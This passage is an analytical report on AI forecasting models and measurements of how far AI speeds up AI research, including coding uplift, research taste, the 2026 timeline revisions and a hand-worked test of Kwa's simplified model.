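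| Ceiling with unlimited coding | Research speedup at 2x coding uplift | Research speedup at 32x coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.04x | 1.2x |
| 20x | 1.13x | 1.8x |
| 200x | 1.21x | 2.5x |

An AC's contribution stays between 1.2x and 2.5x across a hundredfold difference in the ceiling. Even allowing for AC being an easier milestone than SC, coding plays a much smaller role than in AI 2027, where Lifland's median was 8.5x at SC. The middle row also fits Lifland's estimate that AI was speeding up software research by about 1.1x around the start of 2026.

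### Where the five years come from

*AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post announcing the model, divides the shift from January 2027 to December 2031 into four rounded parts. The last column below covers whether each change would also delay a forecast with no feedback loop.

| Change | Delay to SC | Delays a forecast without a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation helps less before SC | About 2 years | No |
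| Experiments need compute | About 1 year | Partly |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year | Yes |
| New estimates of other inputs | About 1 year | Yes |

The first row combines two corrections. One allows for diminishing returns, and the other gives AI a smaller role in the years before a superhuman coder (SC). The interpolation error in AI 2027's code accounts for only half of the second correction. The other half corrects a deliberate choice that the authors now consider too optimistic.

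The two years in the table are close to the combined effect of similar corrections that Lifland had already tried on the old model.

A shortage of chips for experiments limits how much AI can speed up AI research, but it also slows human researchers. Only some of the year attributed to experiment compute is therefore due to a weaker feedback loop between AI and AI research. Including that portion, the weaker loop explains between two and three of the five years' difference.

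Most of the figure in the last row comes from changes to the time horizon trend. About 0.6 years of it arises because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier inputs implied. The comparison uses only 80% horizons, so it leaves out the strong result Claude Opus 4.5 had just achieved at 50%.

This is the closest thing to a published test of a weaker AI speedup in the group's models, but the authors changed several things at once. Removing the speedup from AI 2027's run with shrinking doublings delays its SC by about 19 months, yet the authors attribute a longer delay, two years, to only weakening it. Both figures can be right, because AI's help saves more time when there is more work to do. If the authors had weakened the speedup before they slowed input growth, they would probably have attributed less of the delay to the speedup and more to the inputs.

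The size of the shift also depends on which run of AI 2027's model is used for comparison. The version with constant doublings gave September 2028, which makes the shift three and a quarter years. The AI Futures Model report favors the five-year comparison because the new model's median case also has doublings that get easier.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own forecasts changed less than the model's did. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's overall median for an SC was already 2030, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the easier AC milestone was late 2029.

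### After coding, research taste

After AI does all the coding, the model's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) comes next, and is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) meets a similar standard in virtually all cognitive work.

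In Lifland's December inputs, the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher does. AI takes over from any researcher whose taste is worse than its own. At first this affects only the weakest researchers, so the company gains little, but eventually everyone relies on AI's judgment. The model's formulas give these gains, before any limit on how good taste can get:

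| AI's research taste | Research effort, relative to human taste alone |
|---|---|
| Equal to the median researcher | 1.1x |
| Equal to the best researcher (SAR) | 3.4x |
| Superintelligent (SIAR) | 46x |

An AC probably falls near the first row. Kokotajlo found that under his own settings, AI reached the median researcher's taste when coding was about ten times as fast, somewhat above the median AC's 5.7x.

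The last row is speculative because it extends a pattern among humans to a researcher about nine standard deviations above the median. Kwa has said he has no idea whether such a person would have ideas 50 times as good. The group's evidence for the pattern among humans is a survey with 12 responses. Another objection is that taste comes from watching experiments and goes stale as research moves on. If so, more effective compute alone wouldn't improve taste, and a shortage of experiments would slow its improvement.

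### Can better taste sustain itself?

Better taste makes software improve faster, and better software gives AI better taste. Whether this cycle accelerates depends on two exponents. In the median case, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress harder, so the company needs 2^0.315, or 1.24 times, as much research effort to keep the same pace. The same doubling improves AI's taste by a factor of only 2^0.248, or 1.19. Taste therefore falls slightly behind, and the time for each doubling of the research speedup changes by a factor of

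2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each took about 30% less time than the last.

The exponents are uncertain enough for the answer to go either way. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's inputs, improving taste alone makes successive doublings faster once AI does all the research, with no further gains in coding or compute. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027. (The post also gives 38% as the chance that the whole journey from SC to ASI is as fast as AI 2027's median, which is a separate result.)

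A diminishing-returns exponent of 0.315 already favours acceleration, because it requires returns to research at the top of Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models. With their central estimates, far fewer simulations would accelerate unless AI's research taste also improved faster.

### With the loop switched off

In the group's basic sensitivity analysis, the AC date depends most on how quickly time horizon doublings get easier, the present doubling time, and the horizon an AC needs. None of these sets how much AI helps researchers. The time from AC to ASI depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves, which is central to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Readers can also disable individual features of the model on its website.

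The next table uses the numbers above to estimate roughly how the forecast would change if an input were removed, which a ranking of inputs doesn't show. It is not a run of the AI Futures Model. The estimate uses Kwa's growth rates, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, and the group's median exponent for diminishing returns. AI's multiplier on software research rises from 1.1x at the start of 2026 to 2x four years later, when an AC with the median researcher's taste arrives. After that, the multiplier rises only through better taste.

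| Stretch | AI's help keeps growing | AI's help frozen at the start of the stretch | Reduction in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 to AC | 48 months | 52 months | 8% |
| AC to SIAR | 36 months | 70 months | About half |

Freezing the speedup in 2026 delays the AC by about four months, because the multiplier is well below 2x for most of the four years before the AC and diminishing returns reduce the gain. With the highest ceiling for coding, the multiplier is about 2.5x at the AC, and the delay is still only around five months. After the AC, freezing the speedup nearly doubles the wait.

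The estimate assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate, whereas in the AI Futures Model its growth slows after 2030. Slower growth would lengthen every figure in the table and make the loop matter more. Users' experiments on the website show this effect. With default settings, one user got 2.7 years from AC to ASI, but more than four years when every horizon doubling was equally hard. Another user delayed the AC to about January 2040 in two ways, and both times ASI followed about four years and two months later. The late start probably lengthened the time from AC to ASI, because compute was growing slowly by then.

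Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier dates go with faster takeoffs. He suspects that if an AC takes decades to develop, the world will have so many chips by then that progress afterwards will be extremely fast. In the model, earlier dates do go with faster takeoffs. Among simulations that reach an SC in 2027, 35% have a stronger taste loop than AI 2027's median, compared with 17% of all simulations. This is partly because the AI Futures Model assumes that AI which improves quickly at coding also improves quickly at research taste.

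Both forecasters expect a faster takeoff than the model gives. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 43% chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years, but his overall estimate is 60%. He adds the effects of automated chip design, chip production and general economic growth, and he thinks companies with abundant AI labour would choose research that needs fewer chips. The forecasters therefore rely most on judgment from outside the model when forecasting takeoff, which is also the part of the forecast that depends most on feedback. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

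### How the dates moved in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and METR's revised task set made the trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

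By simple arithmetic, Kokotajlo's two revisions seem to explain his whole shift. At the end of 2025, his AC was about 47 months away. If that wait shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, it becomes 34 months. Going from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, which puts his AC in spring 2028. The wait would be slightly longer if later doublings were quicker, because removing them would save less time.

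Almost none of the April shift came from a changed view of the speedup. The group raised its estimate of current coding uplift, but only to account for the months that had passed. One outside forecaster did cite more acceleration from AI as a reason for shortening his timeline, along with faster progress and an earlier start to superexponential growth. He put full automation of AI research at about early 2031. In the same discussion, the AI Futures Project agreed that a reliable record of coding uplift would be much better evidence than METR's trend.

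By August the group was extrapolating coding uplift directly, alongside time horizons and revenue. This made the speedup central to estimating when an AC would arrive, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence in them.

The August changes had more effect on the period after AC. A then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than the group had thought. In early results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised two of his inputs in response, and Halstead based his own inputs partly on the same evidence. The next table shows what the formula for taste gives with each forecaster's values, keeping the December figure for diminishing returns.

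| Forecaster | How fast AI's taste improves | Best researcher's taste, relative to the median | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7x | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4x | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35x | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4x | 11% shorter |

These modest differences in inputs that nobody can measure well determine whether better taste alone can drive an accelerating feedback loop. The group offset some of the effect by accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

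### The November revision

The forecast dates changed in November because of the speedup itself, after METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace there had doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level they say the AI 2027 scenario reaches five months later.

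Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. An SAR is harder to build than an AC, so their forecasts have changed more than a comparison with the spring's AC dates would suggest.

The December model shows why the new estimate surprised them. If software and compute contribute equally to progress, AI must make software research 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is more than the roughly 2x speedup earlier estimated for an AC, which Kokotajlo had forecast for 2028. Either AI was helping with more than coding, the model limited coding's contribution too tightly, or METR's estimate was too high.

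The 1.7x figure combines a measured change of pace with a guess about how much of that change AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the change of pace would put AI's contribution between about 1.2x and 2.4x. If the pace has doubled but AI accounts for only half of the acceleration, its contribution is about 1.4x. A contribution at the low end of these estimates would be much easier to reconcile with the December model.

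Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, saying they were proprietary and could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lifland and colleagues published their revision quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

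Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there were a deliberate slowdown. He thinks forecasters should have done much of this revising months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress inside their companies.

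## Can a model with weak feedback still give an early date?

In February 2026, METR published Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and AI never takes over research completely. Its median date for AI being able to do 99% of AI research is still 2032. If AI's speedup of research stayed at its January 2026 level instead of growing, the model's equations would put that date only about nine months later.

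### Two equations

The first equation describes how software improves:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

*S* is software efficiency, and S′ is how fast it is rising. *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The labour available for each remaining task is L ÷ (1 − f). The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute, and β measures diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the Jones equation.

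The second equation describes how AI's share of the work grows:

f = logistic(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and *v* sets how steep it is. Kwa gives a range for 1/v, which he calls automation slowness. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for AI to go from doing 50% of tasks to 73%, which is 4.5x at the low end of his range and 67x at the high end.

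| Input | Kwa's assumption | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | 5x a year | 5x |
| *f* in January 2026 | 25–50% | 37.5% |
| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 | 2.85 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 | 0.235 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8–1 | 0.9 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3–1 | 0.65 |
| Human researchers, *L* | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year | |
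| Compute, *C* | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x in 2030, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 | |

Kwa calls these values basically educated guesses, taken from other models and asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the project. His colleague David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which means slower automation.

### How conservative is it?

Kwa deliberately made two assumptions that delay the date. The share of research tasks that AI automates approaches 100% but never reaches it, whereas in the AI Futures Model AI eventually does all the coding. Tasks also can't substitute for one another, so extra work on the automated ones can't make up for slow progress on the rest. The note originally listed a third conservative assumption, that capabilities don't grow superexponentially. METR (2026) removed it a day later, and according to the edited text, growth is slower than exponential because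 of the parameters Kwa chose.

Kwa has since found evidence that assuming no substitution is too strict. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and couldn't substitute for the other half. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double the amount of code written, because the other work needed for each piece of code would take as long as before. The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic therefore implies some substitution, unless most of the extra code is padding or of little use.

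Other simplifications make the date earlier. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function puts no ceiling on progress when chips are short. He also assumes that AI does a task much faster than people as soon as it can do the task, while in the AI Futures Model AI is only somewhat faster at first. According to Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation) in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Kwa's model uses the most optimistic possible assumption about productivity and the most pessimistic possible assumption about bottlenecks between tasks, so the share of tasks AI does determines how much it helps.

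### The published results

The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in a later passage. Kwa doesn't explain the difference, but says he puts little weight on the exact date.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time and draws the others at random. Stronger diminishing returns and slower automation delay the date most. A β of 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and a 1/v above 3.6 moves it to 2036 or later. The other parameters have modest effects, even labour's share of the exponents. His explanation is that labour and compute are both growing quickly, so it matters little which gets more weight.

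Lowering labour's share weakens AI's help with research, but it also makes research respond more to compute. The two effects partly cancel out, so that result doesn't isolate the feedback loop. Isolating it requires holding AI's help constant and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Freezing AI's help

Kwa didn't publish this test. The dates below come from solving his two equations by hand rather than running his code, with steps of six months to a year and every parameter at its midpoint.

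1. Going from 37.5% to 99% of tasks multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks by 165. With a 1/v of 2.85, this takes 165^2.85, or about 2.1 million times the effective compute of January 2026.
2. The midpoints give α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65. A constant in the first equation makes software grow at 5x a year at the start.
3. In the normal run, *f* rises in both equations. In the frozen run, it stays at 37.5% in the first equation but still rises in the second.
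4. Each run ends when effective compute has grown 2.1 million-fold.

If the fast growth in compute and staff lasts through 2029, the normal run reaches 99% in August 2032 and the frozen run in about May 2033. The last column of the table shows how much the growth in AI's help since January 2026 adds to research output, for the same staff, compute and software.

| Start of | AI can do, normal run | AI can do, frozen run | Research output from AI's added help |
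|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1x |
| 2027 | 59% | 58% | 1.09x |
| 2028 | 77% | 76% | 1.23x |
| 2029 | 89% | 87% | 1.43x |
| 2030 | 94.8% | 93.7% | 1.69x |
| 2031 | 97.3% | 96.6% | 1.95x |
| 2032 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 2.22x |
| 2033 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 2.51x |

Removing AI's help altogether gives a date of June 2033, only about a month later than freezing that help. With a labour exponent of 0.21, AI that can do 37.5% of the tasks makes software progress only about 10% faster than without AI.

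The loop is weak mainly because that exponent is small. When AI can do 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets 62 times as much labour as the same staff could have given it in January 2026, but this raises research output only 2.4-fold. Compute has grown about 270-fold by then, which raises research output 47-fold. More compute also allows larger training runs, which make the AI more capable even if the software stays the same.

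AI's help also arrives late, and diminishing returns cancel part of it. Software growth starts at 5x a year and slows to 2.8x by 2032 in the normal run, compared with 2.3x in the frozen run. So in this model, AI's help mainly makes the slowdown smaller.

Other settings give similar savings. With the strongest diminishing returns in Kwa's range (β = 1), the normal run ends in December 2034 and the frozen run about eight months later. With the weakest (β = 0.3) and the highest labour exponent his ranges allow (0.35), the normal run ends in June 2029 and the frozen run in April 2030. This saves ten months, or about a fifth of the wait, compared with a tenth at the midpoints.

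### If compute growth slows earlier

Kwa's phrase "until 2029" could mean that fast growth stops at the start of that year or at the end. The next table includes both readings and a much earlier slowdown, in which compute grows 1.5x a year and staff grows 10% a year from the start of 2027.

| Fast growth in compute and staff ends | Normal run | Frozen run | Months saved by the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
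| End of 2029 | August 2032 | May 2033 | 9 |
| End of 2028 | January 2033 | October 2033 | 9 |
| End of 2026 | Late 2037 | Early 2039 | 14 |

The early slowdown delays both dates by more than five years, far more than freezing AI's help does. The feedback loop saves more months when inputs grow slowly, but it shortens the wait by about a tenth in every row. More help from AI can't make up for the missing compute, because doubling compute raises research output by 61%, nearly four times the gain from doubling labour.

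There was no sign of such a slowdown in mid-2026. In July, Kwa estimated that compute was growing about 3x a year, slightly faster than his model assumes.

### Superhuman researchers before 2036?

After experimenting with this model and variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means something like slower growth in compute and staff from around 2030, no breakthroughs in model design, and no useful new way for companies to use their resources. He thinks a wall is avoidable because companies have already found several things to scale up, including pre-training, reinforcement learning and the time models spend thinking, and one or two more could keep progress going.

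The frozen run supports part of this claim. It assumes that AI never helps researchers more than it did in January 2026, and it still gives 2033 under Kwa's other assumptions. Doubts about the feedback loop are therefore not a good reason to reject a date before 2036.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, slow automation alone is enough to give a date after 2036 if 1/v is above 3.6, although he says that such a date would also take strong diminishing returns. His range for 1/v goes up to 4.2. If values near the middle of the range are the most likely, about a tenth of his simulations draw a value above 3.6. With Rein's range, about a sixth would.

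An AI that can do 99% of research tasks is also not yet a superhuman researcher. People still do the last 1%, and in this model all other research can't proceed until they finish. If that 1% includes choosing which experiments to run, the AI lacks the skill that most distinguishes a superhuman researcher from a coder. At the midpoints, AI reaches 99% in August 2032 but doesn't reach 99.9% until late 2036. Whether the model supports Kwa's deadline therefore depends on which of these levels counts as superhuman, which can't be determined from the equations.

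The most important assumption is that automation is a smooth function of effective compute. Kwa chose the logistic curve because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because it seems natural that each step in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. At the midpoints, each halving of the human share takes about seven times as much effective compute as the last.

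Nobody has tested this for the last few per cent of research. Kwa wanted to check the model against data from before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is almost nothing to compare it with. The curve therefore depends on guesses about its value in January 2026 and its slope.

A small change to the upper end of the automation curve affects the date more than the whole feedback loop does. In the normal run, AI can do 90% of tasks by March 2029, and getting from there to 99% takes about 930 times as much effective compute. If the curve were half as steep after 90%, because the last tasks need judgment or experience that AI acquires slowly, getting from 90% to 99% would take about 860,000 times as much. With every other assumption unchanged, the date would move from August 2032 to mid-2037.

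### Replies to Kwa

Lifland welcomed a model based on uplift instead of time horizons, but thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was definitely more uncertain than the model's output. He said he would need to think more, and perhaps build other simple models for cases where timelines are long, before giving probabilities. His greater uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the claim about any reasonable model, unless it comes entirely from possible walls and deliberate slowdowns.

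Another commenter added stronger bottlenecks to the model, expecting them to be crucial, and found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth in compute had much larger effects. This agrees with the calculations above, though the two-year delay is more than twice the delay from freezing AI's help.

The same commenter pointed to economists who expect bottlenecks to dominate for much longer. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses one such paper, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who call the bottlenecks "weak links". It suggests that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Kwa replied that the disagreement depends on whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Easier automation is plausible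 for coding, where software can check much of the work. But the economists are concerned with whichever tasks turn out to be hardest, and assuming a smooth curve rules out the possibility that a task stays hard.

A third commenter gave some support to the logistic curve, near whose upper end the share of tasks that AI can't do falls as a power of effective compute. The commenter thought the evidence from time horizons was consistent with that pattern, but was uneasy that Kwa's model, like most others, doesn't account for the need for data. Even if experiments generate some of the data, a company usually has to learn from the outside world what a realistic test of a new ability would look like. If collecting such data takes a fixed amount of time, faster research and more chips would both bring the date forward by less than the equations imply.

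## How large is the speedup in 2026?

Kwa's model starts with AI able to do a quarter to a half of research tasks, and Kokotajlo's simple model starts with a coding uplift of 2x. Both are guesses. The available measurements range from 1.04x in a randomised trial to 4x in a poll of Anthropic staff, but they cover different kinds of help from different generations of AI, so averaging them would be a mistake.

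Assuming no speedup is realistic only if AI gives researchers no help now. To choose between assuming that the speedup stays at its current level and assuming that it grows, we need to know how the help has changed, which is harder to measure.

### Trials with open-source developers

In METR's 2025 trial of coding uplift, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. With the AI tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), an uplift of 0.84x. The developers' estimates of the time AI saved them were too high by about 40 percentage points.

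METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, which correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks these figures are too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't reliably say how long each task took.

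The missing tasks would have to make up a large share of developers' work to raise the estimate greatly. If the uplift is 1.1x on the tasks in the trial and 10x on the missing ones, and the missing ones would take up a tenth of a developer's time without AI, the true uplift is 1.2x. For it to be 2x, they would have to take up half. METR believes the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, though the trial may be missing the heaviest users of AI.

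*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reaches a similar result from METR's data. The overall speedup is 6%, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. The speedup is 20% in an estimate that deliberately leans high to allow for the missing tasks.

These trials are the best evidence on coding uplift up to late 2025, but they provide little information about later models or about staff at AI companies, who have better tools and do different work.

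### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers to three versions of the question fell between 1.4x and 2x.

The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. That counts as a tenfold speedup, but without AI she would probably have skipped the dashboard and lost very little. METR considers the value measure closer to what matters for AI research, and it is also closer to research labour uplift in the models' sense.

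Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic polled 130 employees in March and published the result in April. The figure is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large answers. The AI Futures Project estimates that self-reported uplift at Anthropic was 1.25x seven months earlier.

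The samples changed over that period. According to METR, Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff compare how long their current tasks take with how long the same tasks would take without AI. That method would count every dashboard at its full tenfold speedup.

Ryan Greenblatt doubts the 4x figure for another reason. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes it to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost their AI tools but could each do four hours of work in every hour. If that were true, he would expect very capable AI much sooner. His own estimate for research labour as a whole is 1.7x.

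Merged code has risen eightfold, which suggests a still larger speedup, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction.

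Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks compiled from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's own AI, Claude, studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

The index measures a share of the work, which doesn't translate directly into a speedup. With the 26% as the automated fraction in Kwa's formula, the labour available for each remaining task rises by a factor of 1.35, and with the 90% it rises tenfold.

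The increase since February is also far too steep for Kwa's automation curve. In his model, going from 1% to 26% takes at least 200 times as much effective compute, even with the fastest automation he considers, but at his growth rates it increases less than fourfold in six months. Either automation is much more abrupt than he assumed, or the index largely reflects how quickly staff learned to hand over tasks that AI could already do.

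### Has AI progress itself sped up?

A company could save its staff a lot of time without producing better models any sooner. The outcome measures test for this, but by themselves they can't show what caused a change.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch believes that a faster trend began in early 2024, before AI could have helped much with research. Since then, the index has risen at a roughly steady rate of about 15 points a year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on that trend.

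On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview looks like about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, and that maths contributes more to recent gains on Epoch's version. He considers the coding tasks more relevant to a feedback loop. But Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, which was done when only weaker models were available to help. It gave outside reviewers some details that it would not publish.

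In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's investigation that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company looking only for a doubling could miss a speedup as large as 1.7x.

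The 1.7x figure is harder to reconcile with Epoch's index. If every leading company were progressing 1.7 times as fast, the index should rise by about 25 points a year, and the difference would be visible within months. The speedup may be confined to Anthropic, to its unreleased models, or to the kinds of task that count for less in the index. METR may also have overestimated the speedup.

Forecasters had considered a larger acceleration unlikely. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, eight experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute before 2029. Ten superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

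### How coding can speed up fourfold while progress looks steady

A speedup in coding produces a smaller speedup in overall progress, mostly because coding is only one part of research and software is only one part of progress. The next table applies the AI Futures Model's December 2025 formulas to several of the measurements, using the middle value for how much unlimited coding could speed up research. It assumes that software accounts for half of progress and that Epoch's index would rise by 15 points a year without AI's help.

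| Coding uplift | Software research | Overall progress | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x (METR's returning developers) | 1.03x | 1.02x | 15 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 1.13x | 1.07x | 16 |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll) | 1.27x | 1.14x | 17 |
| 32x (automated coder, median case) | 1.8x | 1.4x | 21 |

Under these assumptions, the trial and the poll imply rates of progress that differ by less than two index points a year. One new release can move the index by that much, so we can't tell from the steady trend which is more accurate. The trend is stronger evidence against an overall speedup as large as 1.7x across the industry.

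Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for AI's help to have little overall effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. AI's help could then cause a "growth spurt" that fades once the easy improvements are gone.

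AI may also get better at the tasks that speed up AI research without improving much at other work. Developers can easily check whether an algorithm runs faster, so AI can progress quickly on such problems while it progresses slowly on work that is harder to judge. A feedback loop could then be under way inside a company before a broad index showed it.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

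Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether progress would accelerate even if staff and compute stopped growing. In their model, it would if

returns to research × *e* × *k* > 1

Here *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index, and *k* is the number of points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. They put the returns to research at about 1 and *k* at 6.5, so research effort has to rise by about 15% per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

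To roughly estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's help to engineers was not clearly above zero. If uplift rose from 1x (no speedup) to 4x over those 16 points, each point increased it by about 9%. They think 4x is too high, and add that research output rises by less than the productivity of the people doing the research.

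The next table repeats their calculation with lower estimates. In two rows, research output grows with labour to the power of 0.55, as Greenblatt has suggested.

| Gain over the 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 4x for labour, 2.1x for research output | 5% | 3.2 times |
| 1.7x | 3% | 4.6 times |
| 1.7x for labour, 1.3x for research output | 2% | 8.4 times |

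Ramez Naam has estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer if one replaces the Anthropic poll with Greenblatt's estimate and allows for compute, though their own result sounds much less sceptical.

The threshold is uncertain. If the returns to research are 2.1, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold falls to 7% per point, and Anthropic's 4x, taken at face value, would be enough to meet it. But if research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

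Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), think the feedback is getting stronger. They cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude, in which Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

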